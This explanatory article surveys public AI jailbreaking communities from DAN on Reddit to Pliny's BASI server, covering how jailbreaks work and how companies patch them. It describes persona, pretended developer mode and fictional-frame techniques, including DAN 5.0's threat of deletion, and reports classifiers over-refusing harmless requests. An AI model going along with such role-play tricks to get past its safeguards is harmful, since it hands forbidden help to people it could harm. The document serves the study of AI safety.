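# Public AI Jailbreaking Communities and the Cycle of Patches and Workarounds

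## What a jailbreak is and how companies patch one

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Users began jailbreaking the chatbot ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, and within a month somebody had posted a long role-play prompt, DAN, on the forum site Reddit. Hobbyists have shared such prompts publicly ever since, and companies have kept patching them. A patch is any change to the model, its instructions or a filter around it that is meant to stop a known jailbreak.

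### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a chat model on a vast body of text until it can continue whatever text it receives. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including knowledge that the developer does not want it to pass on. It learns to refuse requests later, in a second and much smaller round of training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *Second Key Update* (2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report. Developers also train models directly on harmful requests paired with refusals.

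Training makes a model more likely to refuse after certain kinds of text, rather than giving it a list of forbidden subjects. Other kinds of text can make a refusal less likely again.

*Jailbroken* (2023) gives two reasons why unusual phrasing has this effect. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and they penalise it for refusing harmless instructions, so a prompt that pushes the model strongly enough to comply can override its tendency to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and reasoning from an enormous range of text but learns refusal from a far narrower set of examples, so it can understand many forms of request that its safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on both ideas, and adds that the narrower training tends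 to overfit, meaning that the model fits the patterns of the training examples too closely.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe giving o3, a model the company had trained to refuse, two requests for the same hazardous information. The model refused the request whose wording hinted a little more openly at bad intent and answered the other in full.

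Refusals are also more uniform than ordinary answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers to the harmless instructions and over 20% of answers to the harmful ones. They then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal and, in a separate run, with one fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned each response within roughly 100 training steps. This suggests that a stock refusal is nearly automatic and has little connection to what a particular prompt means.

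Further training can easily remove such a reflex. In one set-up, harmful answers rose from 24% after safety training to 87% after further training on harmless material. Replacing the stock phrases with more natural, reasoned refusals helped, but the figure still rose from 11% to 70%. These results apply directly to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter, including by removing the refusals. Their relevance to jailbreak prompts is indirect, because an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot retrain the model.

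### The exploit and the request

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stud ​ies jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. It illustrates the basic effect with a model that refuses a dangerous question but answers it in detail when the same question is put inside a jailbreak prompt. The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that it gets answered in a test. The best prompts in the collection reached 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models of 2023.

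A jailbreak prompt has two separable parts. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write a malicious prompt as *x* = *e* | *p*, where *e* is the exploit, the text that defeats the safeguards, and *p* is the payload, the harmful request the user attaches. A shared exploit may end in a blank where the user fills in the request.

Communities trade the exploit because it is the part that strangers can reuse. A prompt built around one request is useless to anyone who wants something else, and it takes more work per answer. An exploit that works with any request can serve thousands of people, including those with purposes its author never considered, and the author can share it without posting a harmful question. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are reusable in this way, but their data could hardly have shown otherwise, because they set out to collect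 general-purpose prompts.

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. Real jailbreaks can fall anywhere between the two. They also differ in how much they degrade the model's answers, and many make them worse. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, singles out jailbreaks that are both universal and highly effective. Anthropic expects that an amateur trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of good answers over weeks or months, and that a jailbreak that is narrow or degrades the answers would not supply them.

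Many jailbreaks are variations on a shared idea, such as asking the model to play a character. A group of these variations is a jailbreak family, and often has a name.

A jailbreak's severity depends partly on uplift, which is what a person can do with a model's help beyond what they could do with other available means. In a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, Anthropic scores uplift along with breadth, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. A technique that is already public gets the top score for ease of finding, but any technique with no uplift gets the lowest overall grade, even if it is public.

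### Four places to act

Retraining the model is the deepest kind of patch and the slowest. In adversarial training, developers create their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that the safety training of models in use often lags behind the newest jailbreaks by months or more.

Patching also causes false positives, harmless requests from ordinary users that a safeguard wrongly blocks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces these to cues in the wording of the training examples. Some cues are harmful in themselves and others are innocent phrases that happened to appear alongside harmful ones, but the model learns to refuse requests containing either. For instance, a model may refuse any question about how to kill something, even when the user is asking about mosquitoes.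 The effect is familiar enough that researchers have built test sets of harmless prompts that merely sound risky, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists several of them.

OpenAI has tried to reduce this trade-off by changing what it rewards in training. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues scored each answer to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and used the product *h* × *s* as the reward. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little, so the model does best when it gives the harmless part of an answer or suggests an alternative. They found that the method made answers safer when a request could have a good or bad purpose, and more helpful overall. Disguising a request should also help an attacker less, because the reward depends on what the answer contains.

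A company can instead change the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of every conversation. This requires no training, so an edit can take effect as soon as the company releases it. It is probably also the weakest patch, because the model reads the system prompt as text alongside the user's messages, and a jailbreak is a way to get the model to follow the user's text instead. A badly written instruction also affects every user at once.

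The third option is to add or retrain a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because the classifier is separate from the main model, a company can update it far more often. Anthropic starts from a reported jailbreak, has a language model write many variations on it, and trains the classifier on the results. Anthropic says a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to make and another hour or two to test, though deploying it can take days. The company allows 1 to 10 days for this kind of fix, and weeks to months for an attack that needs a new type of defence.

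It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Training on variations of the older half cut the attack success rate on the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Both halves came from the same body of testing, so the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones more than an unexpected attack would.

Patching this quickly also produces more false positives. In the same trial, the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff. In under three weeks, the company trained a classifier that blocked one reported technique against its Claude Fable 5 model in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

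Refusal rates look much lower when averaged over all users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and needed 23.7% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the successor to that version refused 0.05% of live queries, or one in 2,000, and used the least computing of the systems compared. But the refusals fall mostly on people whose work is close to the forbidden subject, so a biologist or programmer may run into the classifier every week, while someone who asks for recipes may never notice it.

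Part of that burden is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a minor jailbreak gets the user answers to those requests but not to the dangerous ones. Classifiers can also cover a narrow range of topics. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers it put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 covered only biological weapons, so they did nothing about jailbreaks for any other purpose.

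Finally, a company can ban accounts. Jailbreaking breaks the terms that users accept when they sign up, and Science News Explores warns that users who do it can lose access. The company can ban someone as soon as it identifies them, but the exploit still works for everyone else who has a copy. Bans don't affect most users, but they put at risk people the company misjudges and people who test its systems with good intentions. Some firms offer safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) warns that such promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

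None of the four methods can patch a copy of an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. For models that companies run themselves, they usually stack several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Even so, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

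### The cycle

Since a patch rarely settles the matter, jailbreaks and patches follow one another in a loop:

1. Discovery. Somebody finds an exploit that works. It may be a hobbyist, a professional tester or a researcher with a program that generates candidates.
2. Sharing. The finder posts the exploit, and other users copy it, try it and recommend it. A finder can also go to the company. In coordinated disclosure, a custom from software security, the finder reports a flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix (the embargo) and then publishes. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.
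3. Detection. The company learns of the exploit from a report, from software that reviews past conversations, or from contractors who watch public forums and black markets. Piet and colleagues propose a check that makes use of the split between exploit and request: take a suspicious prompt, swap in other questions that the model normally refuses, and see whether it now answers those as well.
4. Patch. The company makes one or more of the four changes, with the choice depending on how public the jailbreak is, how well it works and how much a fix would disturb legitimate users.
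5. Variation. Users reword the exploit or carry its idea into a new one, and the loop begins again.

Shen and colleagues observed the last two steps in 2023. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November, the attack success rate of about 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tested fell below 0.1. The researchers then altered a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, and the success rate of those prompts rose from 0.477 to 0.857.

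How long an exploit stays useful depends on whether attackers or defenders move faster, and a classifier that nobody updates misses more attacks as new jailbreaks appear. In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that, for the models and subjects guarded by classifiers it had built itself, a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or fewer.

Sharing jailbreaks publicly speeds up the work of both attackers and defenders. In its safeguards report, Anthropic ranks a publicly available universal jailbreak as the most important threat to plan for, but it also counts on bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly to find exploits before a lone attacker can make much use of them. People therefore disagree about whether the community makes AI systems safer or more dangerous. Supporters regard jailbreakers as free safety testers who find flaws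 that companies have missed and push them to fix them. Critics reply that public jailbreaks enable misuse by people who could not have devised the jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the outcome depends on reporting channels, and that companies waste what outsiders find because they offer so few safe ways to report it.

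## Persona prompts and prompt-sharing forums, 2022 to 2023

Public jailbreaking began as a pastime. On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) described it in *A new AI game* as a game in which players tried to get the chatbot to suggest crimes. Many players gathered on r/ChatGPT, the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT's users. Early in 2023, Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* called the forum "one big crowdsourced project" for getting the chatbot to misbehave.

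### DAN and its numbered versions

A 22-year-old student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider, and gave reporters only his first name, Walker, created DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he took the idea from a Reddit forum where users were showing one another how to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or discuss politics as a teenage "mean girl". Others were making "evil" versions of the chatbot. Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he wanted a neutral character that ignored the restrictions, and he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the breakthrough to 15 December 2022.

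The post rose to the top of the forum. Users got DAN to name John F. Kennedy's killer, say it wanted to become a real person, and give the exact minute in 2045 when AI would escape human control. Other answers were uglier, including remarks about Hitler that ChatGPT would normally have declined to make. Much of this was made up, since DAN claimed abilities that ChatGPT did not have. The answers showed that a persona could change what the model would say, which is a weaker result than getting accurate and dangerous instructions from it.

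Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They reworded it until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. On 4 February 2023 a user called SessionGloomy published DAN 5.0, which added a points system. The character lost points each time it refused and would supposedly cease to exist when it ran out. Users had no way to carry out that threat, but this version went viral. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that such models only predict which words are most likely to come next. After a death threat, the likely continuation is text in which the character acts afraid and complies.

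DAN 6.0 and a variant called SAM, for "Simple DAN", followed on 7 February, according to Vice. Different people issued the versions, although the numbering resembles a software company's list of fixes. Some of these people had reasons unrelated to patches. SessionGloomy told Getahun that it was fun to see whether the filters would fail and how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. DAN 6.0 came only three days after 5.0. Users probably made at least some of these versions to compete for attention rather than to repair something OpenAI had broken.

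The makers also complained about ChatGPT itself. Walker thought its restrictions blocked material that didn't need blocking. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked the chatbot's "sociopolitical biases" and wanted to expose them. He also hoped to help programmers by revealing failures. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, compared the fun of jailbreaking to cybersecurity, where people learn by breaking things. Those who spoke to Getahun generally accepted that some filters should exist. SessionGloomy was even considering withholding a new jailbreak because it was too "extreme".

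### Jailbreak Chat

By early 2023 anyone looking for a working jailbreak had to search through forum threads. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, collected the prompts on a website called Jailbreak Chat and added some of his own. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote each one up or down based on how well it worked. The site seems to have been the first public ranking of jailbreaks. Albert also started a newsletter, which had several thousand followers by April.

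Piet and colleagues later reconstructed the site's history from 188 archived copies. Submissions went through brief vetting before they appeared. Logged-in users could vote on them and change their votes at any time, and the site listed prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. The researchers kept 76 exploits after dropping prompts that needed several turns of conversation or had no blank for the user's own request. Albert said in VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch* that once he had an idea for a jailbreak, the biggest challenge was making it work with every kind of question.

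Vote totals are only a rough guide to which prompts work. They build up over months, so a prompt that has stopped working can stay near the top until enough people come back to vote it down. Voters also tried different questions on different models. Piet and colleagues partly accounted for these problems when they simulated which jailbreaks people might have used on a given day. They assumed that a novice picks prompt *i* with probability *v*ᵢ / Σ*v*ⱼ, where *v* is a prompt's net vote count and the sum covers all prompts with a positive count. An experienced user instead picks in proportion to how fast the count is rising, d*v*ᵢ/d*t*. In the simulation, one prompt after another became dominant. Nobody has records of which prompts visitors copied, so the simulation only estimates demand.

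On 9 June 2023, the top prompt instructed ChatGPT to pretend to be in a special developer mode. In another study from that year, a different prompt, AIM, had the most votes, so either the lead changed or the researchers counted differently. Shen and colleagues found that the site stopped updating after May 2023, although archived copies from as late as December still show vote counts.

### Reported patches and measured ones

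Forum users generally assumed that OpenAI read their posts and blocked each prompt in turn. The company did not confirm this to reporters. It declined to comment on DAN to The Washington Post and Vice, and did not immediately reply to Getahun.

OpenAI was more open about its general practice. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the Post in December 2022 that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. In March, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) reported interviews with four people who had worked on the chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that in the weeks after launch the team had gone through the worst examples people had found. Many were jailbreaks, which the team added to its training and testing data for a future model. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, said that some examples had gone viral on Twitter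 and that people had reported others quietly. He expected training to make jailbreaking much harder but was unsure whether the problem would ever disappear.

None of the four mentioned DAN in the published interview. Judging by what OpenAI said about jailbreaks in general, the company very probably knew about DAN and may well have trained on it.

In April a spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme or a network of red-teamers.

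Users' own reports are weak evidence of a patch, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that works on one try in three will look broken to somebody who succeeded yesterday and failed today. The tests that journalists made in February 2023 were just as inconsistent:

- Vice got ChatGPT to play DAN, but in that role it still refused to say the worst word it knew or to reveal a government secret. The reporters thought OpenAI had apparently added filters.
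- Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, could not get DAN to help him steal candy from a petrol station. He estimated that for every Reddit comment saying the prompt worked, two said it did not.
- Fast Company Middle East's *Computer scientists claim to have discovered 'unlimited' ways to jailbreak ChatGPT* recalls that the magazine's own attempt with DAN succeeded.

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, trying each with 40 questions, five times per question. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. They attribute DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI having noticed such prompts and begun to ban them.

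The experiment cannot show this. It includes no earlier score for DAN 5.0, so the later versions may have been better from the start. The totals are also inflated, because ten of the 40 questions dealt with political campaigning and government decisions, which OpenAI was not restricting in practice, and every jailbreak succeeded on those ten every time. Without them, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts, or 29%, while DAN 9.0 still succeeded every time. A 29% success rate fits Gorrell's impression of the Reddit comments fairly well, so DAN 5.0 may have been unreliable all along.

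Albert, who collected jailbreak prompts, doubted that OpenAI was patching them one at a time. He told VentureBeat in March 2023 that they were "not patched that quickly, usually", and that most stopped working because of further training or a new model. He said that fewer than 10% of the older jailbreaks in his collection worked on GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month.

Liu and colleagues found a much smaller effect with prompts from Albert's own site. Without the ten unrestricted questions, their figures give success rates of 83% on GPT-3.5 and 66% on GPT-4. They collected prompts until late April, so the set may include some written for GPT-4, and Albert did not explain what he counted as working. Even so, the gap between their results and his is large enough to cast doubt on any single person's estimate from this period.

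Better evidence comes from testing the same prompt on two dated versions of a model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this with AIM, a prompt that has the model play an amoral chatbot in a story. They asked 100 sensitive questions, with and without AIM, and labelled the answers by hand.

| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
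| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

AIM became much less effective on GPT-4 but worked almost as well as before on GPT-3.5, so a user could have called the same prompt patched or unpatched depending on the model. The drop on GPT-4 does not prove that OpenAI targeted AIM, because a general change in the model could also have weakened the prompt. Answers to the plain questions fell by an even larger proportion, and the June version also followed some harmless formatting instructions less reliably.

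Shen and colleagues got a similar result for GPT-3.5 with prompts from the most widely shared groups. The average attack success rate was 0.685 on the March version and 0.671 on the June version, and it fell sharply only with the November update. No comparable test covers the winter of 2022 to 2023, when DAN's users first reported patches. OpenAI's weekly updates gave it many opportunities to make those early patches, but they remain unconfirmed.

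### A census of shared jailbreaks

The best-known posters were a small part of the community. To measure the wider community, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two public datasets. The researchers classified 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. Of these, 509 came from websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from the datasets.

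The researchers relied mainly on labels users had given their own posts, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", but on r/ChatGPTJailbreak they treated every post as a candidate. Two of them reviewed the prompts from Reddit. As a further check, three people classified a random sample of 400 prompts as ordinary or jailbreak. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement.

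To find prompts copied or reworked from others, the team measured the Levenshtein distance between every pair, which is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. They then sorted the prompts into 131 clusters with the Louvain algorithm, which groups items that have many links to each other and few to the rest.

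Shen and colleagues use "communities" to mean these clusters of texts, not groups of people. Their method compares only wording, so it can split one jailbreak family across several clusters. For example, "DAN" is among the ten most characteristic words of four of the 11 largest clusters.

About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared a small cluster over 42 days. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts across seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and attract variants while the rest soon disappear. Their tests support this only slightly. A sample of prompts from the small clusters had an average attack success rate of 0.644 on the March version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.685 for the large clusters. Timing or a memorable name may have mattered as much as effectiveness.

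Most contributors were casual. Of 7,308 accounts that uploaded prompts of any kind, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those, or 79%, did so only once. But 28 accounts refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average, or roughly 250 in total. About 3% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks may therefore have supplied almost a fifth of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

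These figures count accounts, and one person may have had several. They exclude people who copied a jailbreak without posting one, and contributors to Jailbreak Chat, for which the researchers had no account data.

The prompts grew longer as the year went on. A jailbreak averaged 555 tokens, the word fragments a model reads, or one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, months when OpenAI also released new versions of ChatGPT. Users may have been adding text to get past each update, but across the tested prompts, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

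### The main families

Nearly all the prompts of this period relied on pretence. Liu and colleagues found it in 97% of their 78 prompts, and about 78% used nothing else. They think it was popular because it worked well and required no special knowledge. Inventing a character doesn't take the programming knowledge needed to disguise a request as code. The table lists the three main families of prompts, with dates from news reports and from the collection of Shen and colleagues.

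| Family | General idea | First recorded | Reported fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative persona (DAN) | The user has the model play a character that supposedly has no rules. | Reddit, December 2022 | Users reported failures within days. Shen and colleagues saw its basic form stop spreading after October 2023, possibly because of patches. |
| Pretended developer mode | The user has the model act as though its maker had switched on a special test mode. | 8 February 2023; later top of Jailbreak Chat | It kept circulating until mid-November 2023. |
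| Fictional frame (AIM) | The user places the request in a story with an amoral character. | 11 March 2023; popular on Jailbreak Chat | It lost much of its effect on GPT-4 by June 2023, but hardly any on GPT-3.5. |

The families overlap. AIM also gives the model a persona, and the developer-mode prompts combined several tricks, which made them more than twice as long as the basic DAN prompts. Each family existed by the date given but may be older. For example, the earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues collected is from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after Walker's post.

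Role-play also made jailbreaks harder to detect. When researchers mapped prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter that blocked everything similar to these jailbreaks would also have blocked harmless role-play, one of the chatbot's most popular uses.

### From forums to websites and private servers

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's new jailbreaks in the collection. From September on, websites supplied more than 75%. Most of the websites' share came from FlowGPT, where 254 accounts posted 405 jailbreaks over the year.

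Jay Dang, who had dropped out of a computer science degree at the University of California, Berkeley, founded FlowGPT with Lifan Wang, a former engineering manager at Amazon. According to the Express Tribune, the site recommended AI apps to visitors and let the apps' creators customise their behaviour and earn tips. Forum users had to copy a jailbreak into ChatGPT and hope it still worked, but on the newer sites people packaged a prompt with a model so that visitors could just start typing. Shen and colleagues think the forums increasingly served to advertise these ready-made bots, while underground services were also using jailbreaks. About 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT targeted GPT-3.5 and under 3% targeted GPT-4.

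Part of this move reflects what users chose to call a jailbreak. After removing duplicates from a version of the same collection, Piet and colleagues reviewed the remaining 2,674 supposed jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036, all from FlowGPT, because these were mostly long role-play scenarios for producing sexually explicit stories that nobody could reuse for other requests. Only about 900 of the 2,674 were universal jailbreaks. *FlowGPT* (2024), a study of 165 chatbots on the site, likewise found that entertainment was the most common use and that only some users were trying to jailbreak commercial models. Erotic role-play may therefore have contributed as much to the growth in websites' share as the spread of general-purpose exploits did.

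New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first. They reached websites an average of 23 days later, according to Shen and colleagues. That figure is somewhat uncertain because their first copy of DAN was about 24 days late, and errors of that size could make the lag considerably longer or shorter. There is stronger evidence that Reddit and Discord came first, at least until the autumn, when several new clusters started on the websites.

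Some Discord users deliberately kept their jailbreaks away from the public. One cluster of prompts, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found comments asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, so as to avoid detection. These comments are good evidence that some users thought secrecy would keep a jailbreak working. There is less evidence that it did, although two of the three prompts from smaller clusters that still worked well after OpenAI's November update came from Discord.

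The collection also cannot show how common such secrecy was. Shen and colleagues found their six Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and looking through the 20 largest results. All the counts therefore leave out groups that took more care to hide by staying out of the directory.

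## Organised jailbreaking groups and platform bans, 2023 to 2026

Most accounts that shared a jailbreak in 2023 did so only once. The jailbreakers who drew press attention in the following years stayed active, gathered groups around them and became known by name or pseudonym. The most prominent is an anonymous hacker who posts as Pliny the Liberator.

### Pliny and the BASI server

Pliny took the name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who sailed towards the eruption of Vesuvius. In a 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny, then using the name Pliny the Prompter, said they had never jailbroken anything before language models. Jailbreaking appealed to them partly because they hated being told that something was off limits, and they treated each jailbreak as a personal victory over a company's researchers and resources. They also considered guardrails largely futile and wanted more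 people to see what models could do without them.

Pliny's group is a Discord server called BASI PROMPT1NG. "BASI" appears to stand for "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which Pliny hoped the members would help bring about. VentureBeat dates the server to May 2023, but Pliny's own account in the same article suggests a later start. Pliny claimed to have begun jailbreaking about nine months before the interview, which would be late summer 2023. Pliny also recalled that the first members competed to extract the hidden instructions of custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI did not introduce until November 2023. The server may have opened in May and turned to jailbreaking some months later.

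The BASI Discord server began with Pliny and a handful of friends from Twitter. By December 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode with Pliny and John V, a prompt engineer whom the hosts credit as a co-founder. The hosts write the server's name as "Bossy". That figure counts people who joined and never left, so it is a poor guide to how many members write jailbreaks. BASI probably has the same division between a few authors and a large audience that Shen and colleagues found in 2023.

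Members also used the server to learn jailbreaking. They set one another challenges, and TIME (2025) reported that Pliny worked through approaches with them. On the podcast, Pliny and John V distinguished "hard" jailbreaks from "soft" ones. A hard jailbreak is a single input that anyone can paste. A soft one is a conversation that leads the model towards a forbidden answer over several turns, and the user has to adapt to each reply. Pliny called jailbreaking almost entirely a matter of intuition, and novices can pick up intuition more easily from other people than from a list of prompts. The studies of prompts shared in 2023 largely missed soft jailbreaks because they collected prompts that worked in a single turn.

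Pliny has also published a collection of hard jailbreaks called Libertas. Jailbreak Chat had votes, whereas Libertas users rely mainly on Pliny's reputation. That reputation had grown considerably by September 2025, when TIME put Pliny on its annual list of influential people in AI and reported that Pliny had more than 100,000 followers on X.

Latent Space goes further, saying that a decorative line from Pliny's prompts is so deeply embedded in some models that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. This is plausible because developers train models on web text and people have copied these prompts widely. But it is an anecdote, and would not by itself mean that the models had become easier to jailbreak.

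### Launch-day claims

Pliny is best known for announcing jailbreaks of new models on X within hours of their release. A typical post is headed "JAILBREAK ALERT", names the company and model, and lists a few forbidden subjects on which the model has given answers.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. Pliny posted a prompt that bypassed the model's restrictions at 2:29 that afternoon. Users could paste it into ChatGPT along with their own request. VentureBeat's examples of what it unlocked were mild: explicit song lyrics and attempts to diagnose patients from X-ray images.

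OpenAI patched the prompt, according to VentureBeat. Pliny told the publication that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever fully patched any of their jailbreaks. When people reported that a prompt had stopped working, Pliny could usually get it working again by retrying it a few times or changing a couple of words. Both accounts may be right, since OpenAI could have blocked one wording and missed its close variants, much as Shen and colleagues had found after the ChatGPT update of November 2023.

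On 29 May Pliny packaged a jailbreak as a custom GPT, so users did not need a jailbreak prompt of their own. OpenAI removed it within a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*. In a statement to the news site Futurism, quoted by BGR, the company said it had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". People had already been sharing similar ready-made bots on FlowGPT, but this one was on OpenAI's own website, where the company could delete it. Deleting the bot did not fix the exploit it used. BGR's writer expected OpenAI to study the bot's instructions and block similar ones, though the company did not mention this in the quoted statement.

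OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Pliny declared them "liberated" on 6 August. The post listed methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. Pliny added that the jailbreak "Took some tweakin!", according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

Since nobody can patch a downloaded copy, OpenAI took its main precautions before the release. In what it called "worst-case fine-tuning", it deliberately retrained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, then measured what it could do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model remained below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI also announced a $500,000 red-teaming challenge.

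OpenAI had assumed in its test that an attacker could remove the refusals, so Pliny's success did not contradict its conclusion. To dispute that conclusion, a critic would need to show that the model's answers were more useful to an attacker than OpenAI had measured, and a list of subjects on which the model answered cannot show this.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5, also in August 2025, professionals as well as hobbyists were claiming jailbreaks on launch day. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers said within a day that they had jailbroken the model. One of them, the AI security company NeuralTrust, said it had obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three inputs. Companies that sell protection for AI systems have a commercial reason to announce such results quickly, and hobbyists can gain a reputation by doing so.

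An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5 underwent about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, but that figure does not show how often attacks still succeeded. OpenAI had also published GPT-5's results on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, which were comparable to those of o3 and GPT-4o. This evidence gave little reason to expect GPT-5 to resist jailbreaking for much longer than its predecessors had.

These posts are good evidence that somebody got at least one forbidden answer from a new model. The evidence is stronger when the poster publishes the prompt, as Pliny did for GPT-4o, because other people can try it. Pliny probably adapted an older technique, since four hours leaves little time to invent one. If so, OpenAI's newest safety training still had a weakness that jailbreakers had found in earlier models.

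Several other things remain unknown after a launch-day claim:

- **How often the jailbreak works.** An attack success rate requires a count of failures, and people rarely post those. Pliny's remark about needing "a few retries" suggests that some of these prompts work only part of the time.
- **Whether the answers are correct.** A model can write a confident recipe that would fail in a laboratory. BGR also pointed out that people could probably have found the Godmode bot's answers online, though more slowly.
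- **Which safeguards the jailbreak defeated.** A drug recipe from Claude Opus 4, for instance, would have revealed nothing about its classifiers, which covered only biological weapons.
- **How many attempts on other models failed.** Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that the hardest systems were those with restricted inputs, such as voice only, and those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation. Pliny named DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot as examples of the latter.

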